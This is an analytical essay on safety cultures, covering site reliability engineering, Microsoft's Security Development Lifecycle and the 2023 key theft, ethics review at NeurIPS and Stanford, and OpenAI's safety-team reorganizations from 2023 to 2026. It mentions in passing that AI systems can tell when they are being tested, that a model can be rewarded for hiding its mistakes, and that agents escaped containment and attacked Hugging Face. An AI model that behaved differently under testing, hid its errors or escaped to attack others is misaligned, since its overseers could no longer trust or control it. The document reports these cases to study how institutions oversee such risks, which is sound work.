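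Koen Holtman, an engineer who works on mathematical models of AI safety, defines a safety culture as a shared set of written and unwritten rules for making safety decisions when science does not give a clear answer. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) gives the example of a bridge designer who divides the known strength of the steel by three to allow for bad batches, extreme weather and dangerous vibrations. The number three is partly customary, but the method works because the designer has a measured strength to divide. An AI company with an excellent safety culture would still not know what to measure or how large a margin to leave.

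AI systems can also be harder to test than pipe joints, which do not change when an inspector examines them. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. As with Byrnes's level 4 laboratories, someone has to invent a reliable test before anyone can require its use.

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is too strange for the older lessons, and cite *site reliability engineering*, the discipline of keeping large online services running, as a success within the software industry. Engineers at companies such as Google agree with managers in advance on an "error budget", the amount of downtime a service may have. For a service that must be available 99.9% of the time, the budget is about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once downtime has used up the budget, the engineers have to wait to launch new features. Senior managers can usually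 override the rule, but they have to explain their decision afterwards, so they seldom do it lightly.

This is a good example of people committing themselves to a limit before they come under pressure, which is what Gehman wanted from NASA. But it is easier to do for a website than for a dangerous AI model, because engineers can detect an outage within minutes, an outage costs the company money, and a large service has enough small failures each year for its staff to learn from them.

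## Software security at Microsoft

Both sides of the dispute over whether AI safety should be a separate field cite computer security as a precedent. Critics say that after security became a separate field, ordinary programmers kept writing dangerous code while specialists patched the worst of it. Supporters say that specialists worked out most of the precautions programmers now take. Microsoft's history bears on both claims, because the company started with a few specialists who looked for flaws in other people's code and later gave much of the work to the programmers.

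### From worms to a mandatory process

In early 2000 Microsoft set up a central group called the Secure Windows Initiative. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, its two or three members were supposed to review all the code in Windows and report flaws for others to fix. Lipner, one of Microsoft's security managers, called this "a completely naive approach". Windows 2000 had about 30 million lines of code, so three people each checking 1,000 lines a day would have needed 40 years to read it once. The group turned to training and advising product teams, but Lipner told DevX that by the end of 2001 there was clearly more to do.

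In July 2001 Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), infected about 359,000 machines in under 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many customers had not installed it. A second worm, Nimda, followed in September. In December Michael Howard, a Microsoft engineer, spent two hours explaining such flaws to Bill Gates and gave him a copy of his book on secure programming, as Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022).

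Gates wrote to all employees on 15 January 2002 that when they faced a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register printed the memo in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), with a sceptical introduction noting that Gates's example of good work, a change to the Outlook email program, had taken years of public humiliation. But Microsoft then stopped work on Windows. A slide from USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): “Trustworthy Computing* cites a newspaper report that 7,000 programmers would spend February on security training instead of development. The halt lasted about two months, and programmers used much of it to review code.

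Worms continued to spread through Microsoft's software. In January 2003 Slammer used a flaw in Microsoft's database software, SQL Server, to reach most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes. In August Blaster exploited a flaw that was also present in Windows Server 2003, the first version released after the halt. Reviewers had missed the flaw, but a defence that Microsoft added when compiling the program seems to have prevented the worm from taking over that version. In 2004 senior managers approved a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), and made it mandatory for nearly all software that handled personal data, was used by organisations or connected to a network.

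### How the process worked

Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe the main steps:

1. **Training.** Engineers take a security course every year, because attacks change.
2. **Threat modelling.** The product team lists what its software must protect, how an attacker could get at it, and how likely each attack is. It then chooses a defence against each one.
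3. **Design and coding rules.** Programs run with as few permissions as possible, features that few people need are off by default, and programmers avoid commands that often cause flaws.
4. **Testing.** Engineers read one another's code and scan it with automatic tools. They also use *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program malformed data to see whether it breaks.
5. **Final review.** Two to six months before the software is finished, the central security team examines it and may try to break in.
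6. **Response.** After release, engineers investigate each reported flaw and change the earlier steps so that they catch similar ones.

The central team considered threat modelling the most valuable step and did not rely on break-in tests to make software secure. If the final review turned up many flaws, the right response was to go back and find out why the earlier steps had missed them.

An attack in 2007 illustrates the last step. Attackers exploited a flaw in the code that loads animated cursors, which was present even in the new Windows Vista. Microsoft had fuzzed this code, but only with files that contained one header, and the flaw was in how the code handled a second. Engineers then added files with a second header to the tests. The code was older than the SDL, and in *Trustworthy Computing*, written five years after the memo, Howard includes fixing old code first among the lessons.

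Lipner and Howard are less clear about who could block a release. A team outside the product group did the final review, but they call it "not simply a pass/fail exercise" and say that it gave the product team and top management a picture of the risks. Microsoft's later guidance was firmer. If the security adviser and the product team could not agree, the product could not ship unless senior executives decided otherwise. The specialists could stop a release by default, but the executives who could overrule them were also responsible for sales and schedules. The head of NASA was likewise responsible for schedules when he overruled his safety officers in 2006.

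### Counting flaws before and after

Lipner and Howard report that Microsoft issued fewer serious security bulletins, its public notices about flaws, for Windows Server 2003 in its first year than for Windows 2000. It issued only one in two years for the new version of the web server that Code Red had attacked. They thought it premature to claim that the SDL had worked. Microsoft later published more counts:

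| Products and period after release | Flaws in the earlier version | Flaws in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Windows XP and Windows Vista, one year | 119 | 66 |
| SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 2005, three years | 34 | 3 |

SQL Server 2005 was one of the first three products to go through the whole process from start to finish, according to Microsoft (2005).

These are Microsoft's own figures, and they count reported flaws, so they depend on how hard people looked. If a product has *V* flaws and outsiders have a probability *q* of finding each one in the period, the expected count is *qV*. Vista's count was 45% lower than XP's. If better tools made researchers twice as likely to find any given flaw in Vista, it had about 72% fewer flaws than XP. If they were half as likely to find it because fewer people used Vista, it had about 11% more. The SQL Server result is harder to attribute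 to a change in *q*, which would have had to fall by a factor of more than eleven to account for the whole drop, though Slammer drew a lot of attention to the older version.

Microsoft also tested whether flaws that outsiders had found in old products affected new ones. Lipner and Howard say the new versions blocked a growing share of them. This is a fairer comparison because the amount of searching is the same for both versions, but it misses any flaw that exists only in the new code. Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing*, a ten-year review, reports that security experts inside and outside the company thought Windows had become much harder to attack. The SDL probably reduced the number of serious flaws, but nobody can say by how much.

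### The stolen key

In May 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations, including the US State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how they got in. The Board was a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyberattacks for the US government.

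Microsoft's email service let in anyone who presented a digital token signed with one of the company's secret keys. The hackers obtained a key from 2016 and used it to sign their own tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open organisations' accounts as well. It should also have expired years earlier. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a large outage. It had not finished an automatic system for replacing them or set up an alert for old keys.

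The Board judged that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate" and that the company had drifted from the priorities in Gates's memo. It also criticised Microsoft for publishing a likely explanation of the theft in September 2023 and not correcting the post until March 2024, though the company had soon found that it lacked the evidence. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

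Individual parts failed in this intrusion, and any of several repairs would have prevented it or made it much smaller. The case for blaming the organisation is that so many of those repairs were missing at once. Unlike most accident investigators, the Board also asked Microsoft's competitors what precautions they took. Google, for example, had redesigned its identity system after a 2009 attack that the industry links to the same hackers. This comparison makes the Board's verdict on Microsoft's culture more convincing than a list of the company's bad habits would be, although the Board didn't compare numbers of break-ins.

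A good threat model might have caught the mix-up between consumer and business accounts. But Microsoft designed the SDL around software releases, and a review before release cannot check whether staff are still replacing keys years later. Microsoft had also broken up its central Trustworthy Computing group in 2014 and moved the staff into an engineering division and the legal department, and AI companies are now trying similar mergers. The timing alone does not show that the reorganization contributed to the failures of 2023.

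Microsoft had begun a new programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* objects that Microsoft did not halt development of its main products, as it had in 2002. The new programme used more than 25 times as much labour as the 2002 halt, when 7,000 people stopped for two months, but a halt also keeps new features from competing with security work for engineers. The Board had recommended that Microsoft consider delaying features for that reason.

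Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant sign-in methods now protect 99.97% of the company's user and device combinations, and that more than 99% of full-time employees have completed mandatory training. The sign-in figure measures a barrier to attackers, but the training figure measures only course completion. Microsoft also has deputy security officers and a central risk register. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as met, three as nearly complete and twelve as well advanced. Microsoft also says that it has repaired more than 550,000 serious flaws in open-source software and that AI can find flaws faster than people can. Because better searching raises the number of repairs, that total doesn't show whether the software is getting safer.

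All of these reports come from Microsoft. The US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, so they could not check the company's progress. That July, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that the company's first patch had not fully fixed.

### What programmers and specialists each contributed

Under the SDL, ordinary engineers did most of the security work. Lipner and Howard say that Microsoft deliberately kept the central team small. That team gave each product team an adviser, called a "security buddy", from planning until release, but the product team had to solve its own problems. Lipner (2019), in *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software*, credits much of the programme's success to a central team that helped developers instead of measuring their compliance. He knows the programme well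 because he helped to run it, but for the same reason he is hardly a neutral source.

The engineers could not have started without the specialists, who wrote the courses, ran the final reviews and kept the process up to date. Lipner and Howard call a team of such specialists critical to the SDL. They also thank several university researchers for their comments. Some of the methods came from universities. Barton Miller at the University of Wisconsin invented fuzzing in 1988, and the defence that seems to have blocked Blaster resembled one that academic researchers had published in 1998.

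Critics of a separate field can fairly point out that its useful methods did not reach ordinary programmers until the worms and Gates's memo gave Microsoft a reason to teach them. In 2005, more than 15 years after Miller's work on fuzzing, Lipner and Howard described Microsoft's heavy use of the technique as fairly recent. They also complained that graduates who had studied security were more likely to have learned about cryptography than about the programming mistakes that worms exploited.

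The field of security research was still needed after Microsoft had applied its lessons, because new kinds of attack kept appearing and engineers with a product to finish had little time to study them. *Looking Backwards (and Forwards)*, a panel discussion from 2022, marked 20 years of a US National Science Foundation programme that funds academic research on security.

### Where other industries put their specialists

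In 2026 some security professionals argued that companies that use AI need safety specialists as much as the companies that build it do. They cited eight mature industries that had supposedly all learned to place specialists with the operator of a technology. The rules in those industries only partly support this.

| Industry | Who has the main duty once the product is in use | Does it fit the claim? |
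|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Airlines, which must run a safety management system | Yes |
| Nuclear and chemical plants | The plant's operator | Yes |
| Shipping | The company that runs the ship | Yes |
| Banking | The bank that uses a financial model, even if it bought the model | Yes |
| Food | Food businesses, though a small café needs no specialist | Partly |
| Medical devices | Mainly the manufacturer, with reports from hospitals | Partly |
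| Medicines | Mainly the company that holds the licence | No |
| Cars | Manufacturers and their suppliers | No |

The shipping rules, which grew partly out of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, are a good example of the claim. They require the operator to name someone ashore who has direct access to its top managers. Operators seem to get this duty when they are large organisations that make many decisions about how to use the product, unlike drivers, who do not employ safety engineers, or patients, who do not run drug trials. A bank using AI to approve loans fits that description much better than a person asking a chatbot for advice. The rules show only where regulators want the specialists, not how many accidents the arrangement prevents.

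An operator's specialists can also be helpless if the manufacturer keeps a hazard from them. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and left it out of the pilots' manuals. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The safety department of the first airline to lose one had little chance of finding the danger beforehand.

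The theft of the Microsoft key is evidence for both arrangements. The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, because its security staff had written an alert for unusual access to mailboxes. But the alert used a log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence. The British victims did not have such detailed logs, which made it harder for their government's security agency to check what Microsoft told it. Once the State Department had reported the intrusion, only Microsoft could cancel the key.

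## Impact statements and ethics review in AI research

Nobody employs all AI researchers, so nobody can give them all orders the way Microsoft could order its programmers to take a security course every year. Conferences come closest to this power because careers in AI research depend heavily on getting papers accepted. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest, began requiring every author to write about the effects of their work on society.

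### What NeurIPS asked for

According to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed in 2018 that researchers should discuss both the good and the bad consequences of their work in the papers they submit. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) made this a rule by requiring a statement of the work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit, and if a paper was very theoretical, its authors could write that the statement was not applicable.

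Reviewers checked whether each paper's impact statement was adequate and could flag ethical concerns, but they could not reject a paper for a poor statement alone. Almost all authors only had to write the statement. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed a problematic dataset.

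Prunkl and colleagues compared the rule with older requirements in other fields, rather than analysing the statements, and doubted that computer scientists could do the task well without help. A sociologist would not be expected to write a section on whether a method is computationally feasible. They cite a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects in their grant applications. Very few mentioned the environment, none mentioned future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects.

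### What the authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examines the impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The mean length was 169 words and the median 138. The team treated any statement over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to decide which authors had in effect opted out. They counted 185, or about 10% of papers. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications. Because a 70-word paragraph of generalities counted as an attempt, the share of authors who made little effort was probably higher than 10%.

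To check whether impact statements discussed harms, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative". The positive words appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and the negative words 3.6 times. About 80% of statements contained at least one negative word. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude proxy. It could overstate the discussion of harms because "negative" is also a technical term in machine learning, as in "false negative", and it could understate it because an author can describe mass surveillance without using any word on the list.

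Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 impact statements and sorted their contents by theme. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary, 24% of the sample discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% labour. Safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, but authors in general raised topics from both fields. Some authors, however, left out negative effects or said there were none.

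The statements showed other signs of boilerplate. Some authors worked through the bullet points in the conference's template, and others discussed only the benefits for their own branch of machine learning. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. Only 16% sought outside help.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and the paper credited people whose main contribution was this analysis. Although every researcher was asked for a statement, the most thorough one came from a team that had assigned the work to particular people.

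### The checklist and the flags

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory impact statement after a year. According to its organisers, authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) announced the replacement in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. The checklist covered matters such as whether outsiders could reproduce the results, and authors also had to say whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. NeurIPS told them that answering "no" was generally not a reason for rejection. Any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page, but authors could use it for something else.

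The organisers also expanded ethics review, which they described as "educational, not prohibitive". In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report recruiting 105 ethics reviewers from many disciplines. Ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, or about 3%. The conference accepted eight papers on the condition that they address ethical concerns, and all eight eventually received final acceptance. It rejected one paper because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

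Whether a paper was flagged depended a good deal on who read it. As part of a wider experiment, the organisers sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22/882, or about 0.6, so the overlap was probably not due to chance alone.

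The ethics experts disagreed too. Bengio and colleagues' figures imply that, where two experts reviewed a flagged paper, both saw no ethical issue in about 35% of cases and they split on another 26%. Some ordinary reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Reviewers also missed papers that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons. The organisers found these papers late in the process by searching for the datasets' names, a method that cannot replace judgement but applies the same test to every paper.

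### Stanford's review before the money

Around the same time, Stanford University introduced an ethics review for AI researchers to complete before starting their projects. American universities already have boards that review experiments on people, but under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) set up a panel to cover these effects, the Ethics and Society Review, which they describe in *ESR*. A large AI institute at the university agreed to withhold grants until researchers had completed the review.

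Applicants described the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also had to state a principle that researchers in their field should follow and explain how their own design applied it. The organisers added this second requirement because applicants in early rounds had named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The panel included computer scientists, doctors, philosophers and sociologists, and at least two members read each proposal. The panel could recommend against funding, but the institute kept the final decision.

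In its first year the panel reviewed proposals for six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked for a further response on 16 of the 41 proposals (39%), including all six for large grants, and eventually supported every project. One of the large grants was for AI tutoring software meant to keep students enrolled. The panel pointed out that such software could score well by concentrating on the students who were easiest to keep, at the expense of poorer students, who drop out more often. It also asked whether schools would use the software to replace teachers. The researchers promised to design it for classrooms with a teacher present, test it with diverse groups of students, and consult experts on educational equity.

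The panel sometimes accepted weaker commitments. Researchers who wanted to use a device to measure stress at work had promised only to take privacy seriously, even though an oppressive employer could use the device to watch its staff. After a discussion, they agreed to explain its privacy features in all their papers. That may influence other designers, but it would not stop an employer from building a version without those features.

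In a survey of the small-grant researchers, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. Researchers on 23 of the 35 projects replied, so if the review had influenced none of the other 12, the share would be about 38%. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of what researchers thought beforehand, and a few people had applied because they liked the idea of the review. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name something concrete they had changed. One was thinking of redesigning a project on well-being in buildings with privacy at its center. Six others said it was too early to point to a change but expected the review to shape their work. Another said the panel's concerns were about data collection, which the team had already finished.

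### Timing, consequences and help

| | NeurIPS statement, 2020 | NeurIPS ethics flag, 2021 | Stanford review |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | After the work | After the work | Before the grant |
| What researchers stand to lose | Almost nothing | Very rarely, acceptance | The grant |
| Who helps them | Nobody, unless they ask | Two ethics reviewers for most flagged papers | A panel that reads every proposal |

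Research is easier to change early in a project. Researchers who learn of a privacy problem before they collect data can ask different questions, but if they first hear about it at a conference, they may have to throw away a year's work. Review bodies also differ greatly in how often they intervene. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected or set conditions on nine of 9,122 submissions on ethical grounds, about one in a thousand, while Stanford's panel delayed more than a third of the proposals it reviewed.

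Stanford changed all three things at once, so its results cannot show which mattered most. In the survey, 67% of researchers whose proposals the panel had sent back reported an influence on their design, not much more than the 58% overall. This is limited evidence that much of the influence may have come from knowing that somebody would read the statement. An engineer recalled the team's reasoning: "We don't want to be embarrassed by not having thought about obvious downstream harms."

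The panel raised a new risk on 26 of the 35 small projects, but offered a way to deal with a risk on only six and suggested a collaborator on two. Several researchers wanted more guidance. One in medicine said the review had not helped with the hard part, which was deciding how important an ethical concern is. Microsoft's security advisers, by contrast, brought established defences against known kinds of attack.

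### Do flags change the research?

Earlier studies of conference ethics rules mostly looked at one year at a time, so they could not follow what authors did after a rejection. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tracked this for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes reviews even for papers it rejects. They found 2,498 submissions with an ethics flag, 1,857 of which had been rejected or withdrawn. They then searched for later public versions, compared them with the original submissions by hand, and kept 446 resubmissions.

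| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible that bore on the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Changes to the 76 papers in the last row included new safety tests, the removal of names from data, and new limits on who could download the data. Nishi and colleagues also read the full reviews of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the conference rejected the paper. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment suggests that this is fairly safe for authors because the next committee will probably not raise the same concern. One of the three researchers who agreed to an interview compared peer review to a "coin flip".

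The 83% may include authors whose papers were flagged without good reason, so it is not the share who ignored good advice. If 35% of the ICLR flags were groundless, like those on which both NeurIPS experts saw no issue, about 290 of the 446 papers had a real problem, and the 76 papers with substantive changes would be about 26% of those. The true effect could also be smaller than 17%, because researchers revise their methods for many reasons and the study has no comparison group of papers without flags. The sample also leaves out projects abandoned after a flag, accepted papers, and research that nobody started because they expected trouble.

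There is modest evidence that ethics review sometimes changes how researchers carry out a project, but very little on whether it changes which projects they choose. Nishi and colleagues recommend a review at an early stage, and want authors who resubmit a paper to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence. The second proposal would need few new procedures, since NeurIPS already required authors in 2020 to declare whether another venue had rejected the paper in the past year and to summarise what they had changed since.

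### What conferences require now

The main conferences have kept these routines and in some cases tightened them. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they lack the checklist. For 2026, it recruited ethics reviewers to read up to five papers each, mostly during two weeks in July (NeurIPS, 2026). It now requires dataset submissions to its evaluations and datasets track to include its new "Responsible AI" fields. NeurIPS tells reviewers in that track to reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harms, and says that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason for rejection.

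The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) still uses impact statements. In 2026 it did not count them toward its eight-page limit, and it exempted position papers, which are supposed to explain their impact anyway. In natural language processing, authors fill in a checklist about topics such as data collection and potential impacts, and a misleading answer can get a paper rejected without review. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that the completed checklist would appear with each accepted paper. Publication gives authors a reason to answer carefully, because readers can compare the answers with the paper.

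None of these rules moves the main review ahead of the research, and they apply only to submitted work. In 2020 more than a third of NeurIPS papers had an author from industry, so the conference reached many people at the companies building advanced AI. But those companies now usually describe their strongest models in reports they publish themselves. OpenAI did so for GPT-4 in 2023, and withheld the model's size and the details of its training data.

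Even when a company did submit such work, the conference had little control over what happened to the model. Full papers were due on 5 June 2020, and OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 later that month, before the reviewers had made any decisions. The reviewers could have asked for a better impact statement, but only OpenAI could have delayed the release.

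## OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has tried both designs since it released GPT-3. In 2023 it gave a separate team its own safety problem, and by 2026 it had put its safety staff under a research executive. Outsiders know about these changes from company announcements, memos that reporters saw, and former employees. These accounts mostly match on what happened but differ on the reasons.

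### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on "superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than people. Its existing methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, relied on people to judge a model's behavior, and people could not reliably judge a system so much smarter than they are. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

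The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do most of the remaining work. The researchers would train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate the answers. They would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models and check that their tests caught the worst cases.

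This was a specialist team, but OpenAI didn't think its members had to come from a specialist field. In its announcement, OpenAI called the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited experts who had never worked on alignment. Other teams remained responsible for ChatGPT and for problems such as misuse and bias.

OpenAI also promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received close to that amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. One of them said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth.

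These readings imply very different shares of OpenAI's computing power. If that power doubled every year, giving the team a fifth of the July 2023 amount each year would have meant 20% of the company's total in the first year and 2.5% in the fourth. The same fifth spread evenly over four years would have been 5% in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth. If OpenAI had meant to provide most of it at the end, it could have given the team almost nothing for three years without breaking its promise.

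In practice, the team received a share of the ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Managers usually refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Superalignment had a public promise but lacked the protected budget that a separate team is supposed to have, and the people in charge of research decided how much of the promised computing power it received.

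The team did publish some work, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Once Sutskever stopped coming to work, nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share of computing power.

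Sutskever left in May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was ending the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In reply, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, praised Leike's work and called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They wanted more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. OpenAI later gave similar reasoning for merging safety with research.

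OpenAI's own announcements document the promise. The evidence for the shortage comes from anonymous sources and from Leike, who described part of it on the record. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. People who resign sometimes exaggerate to justify their decision, but people leaving OpenAI also had a strong reason to say nothing, because their separation agreements let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this clause and that OpenAI had never used it, but the clause still makes the silence of earlier leavers poor evidence that they were content.

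Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company began the year with about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, and had about 16 by August. He thought those who left had given up one by one. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, described the loss as "more than half", though 14 out of 30 is slightly less than half.

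The newsletter also reports that of the 29 OpenAI employees who co-wrote four papers from 2019 and 2020, only five were still at the company in October 2024. That is a loss of about 30% a year. At that rate, six or seven people out of 30 would have left in eight months, about half Kokotajlo's figure. The comparison is crude because the papers all shared a co-author, a policy researcher, and their authors may not have been typical employees.

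### Advisers and the board

That co-author, Miles Brundage, led AGI Readiness, a team that advised OpenAI's leaders on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for the technology it was trying to build. When Brundage resigned in October 2024, OpenAI broke up the team. Its economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and the other members joined various teams.

Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He left mainly to be more independent. He thought it reasonable for companies to restrict what their researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the restrictions had "become too much" for him. He also said he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought. The Obsolete Newsletter quotes a reader who took this to mean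 that the executives and board weren't listening, but this is a guess, since Brundage also praised the company's growing investment in safety.

Some of his projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was then building. Altman had asked Achiam to work across the company, including on its culture, to help OpenAI succeed in its mission. The Next Web calls the team Superalignment's successor, though the two teams' names were more alike than their work. Mission Alignment lasted 16 months, until February 2026, when Achiam became "chief futurist". He resigned from OpenAI that July. If Kroll and colleagues are right that managers cannot simply install a culture, making one small team responsible for a company's culture was always going to be difficult.

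Eleven days after Leike's resignation, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of its four leaders, so he would have been reviewing his own decisions. Later that year OpenAI made the committee independent of management, and Altman was no longer a member. The Decoder reported that Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release.

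The committee's legal position improved further when OpenAI became a for-profit public benefit corporation. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the change, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from the company. The group thinks the most important is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide about safety and security. On paper, the committee comes closer to independent authority than any of the teams did. But its members are outsiders with other jobs and can act only on problems they hear about.

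### The merger with research

In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left the company. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis and reported to Glaese.

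Chen's public reason was that safety staff should be involved in decisions earlier and more directly. He wrote in a memo to employees, which WIRED's Maxwell Zeff saw, that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner after training, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". This is a sensible reason to merge the teams, because a four-week review causes much more trouble when launches are six weeks apart than when they are six months apart. It is also an admission that safety staff had less time for each model.

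The history of Superalignment lends the merger some support. That team ran short of chips after it lost its one influential leader, and Glaese, who runs both research and safety, should find it much easier to get them. Her staff can also act earlier. If a training run is rewarding a model for hiding its mistakes, a safety researcher working on the run can have the reward changed in the second week. Outsiders cannot tell whether this now happens at OpenAI without internal records that companies rarely publish.

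The drawback of the merger is that one executive, Glaese, is now responsible both for advancing research and for finding reasons to hold it back. If her safety staff and researchers disagree, she can settle it herself, and the board may never hear that anyone objected. After the *Columbia* accident, investigators wanted NASA to keep those duties separate. OpenAI's merger combined them, although the board's committee remained outside the research chain of command.

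The change was smaller than it might seem. The Next Web counts it as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, and even Superalignment had depended on the vice president of research for computing power. OpenAI has therefore tried a separate team that research managers could deprive of resources and an integrated one that they run directly. It has not tried a safety team with its own budget and the right to stop a launch, so its record provides little evidence of how that arrangement would work.

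Zeff's report appeared on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents began an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The timing is poor evidence that the merger caused the attack, because engineers had presumably built the test environment and trained the models before the reporting lines changed. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites a later WIRED report that the alignment teams were undergoing a "messy reorganization" when these escapes came to light. The reorganization might have slowed the response, but nobody has shown that it did.

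The departures are also hard to interpret. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, Axios lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who left after less than a year. But the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy left at about the same time, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. One of Axios's sources described the changes as an overdue clearing out of weak managers. Listing only the safety leaders suggests that they left over safety, but for most of these people there is no public evidence of that.

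### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team, formed in 2023, assessed whether the company's models could help cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain the danger. Engadget reported during the July merger that OpenAI still had a Head of Preparedness, hired earlier that year. On 17 August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July.

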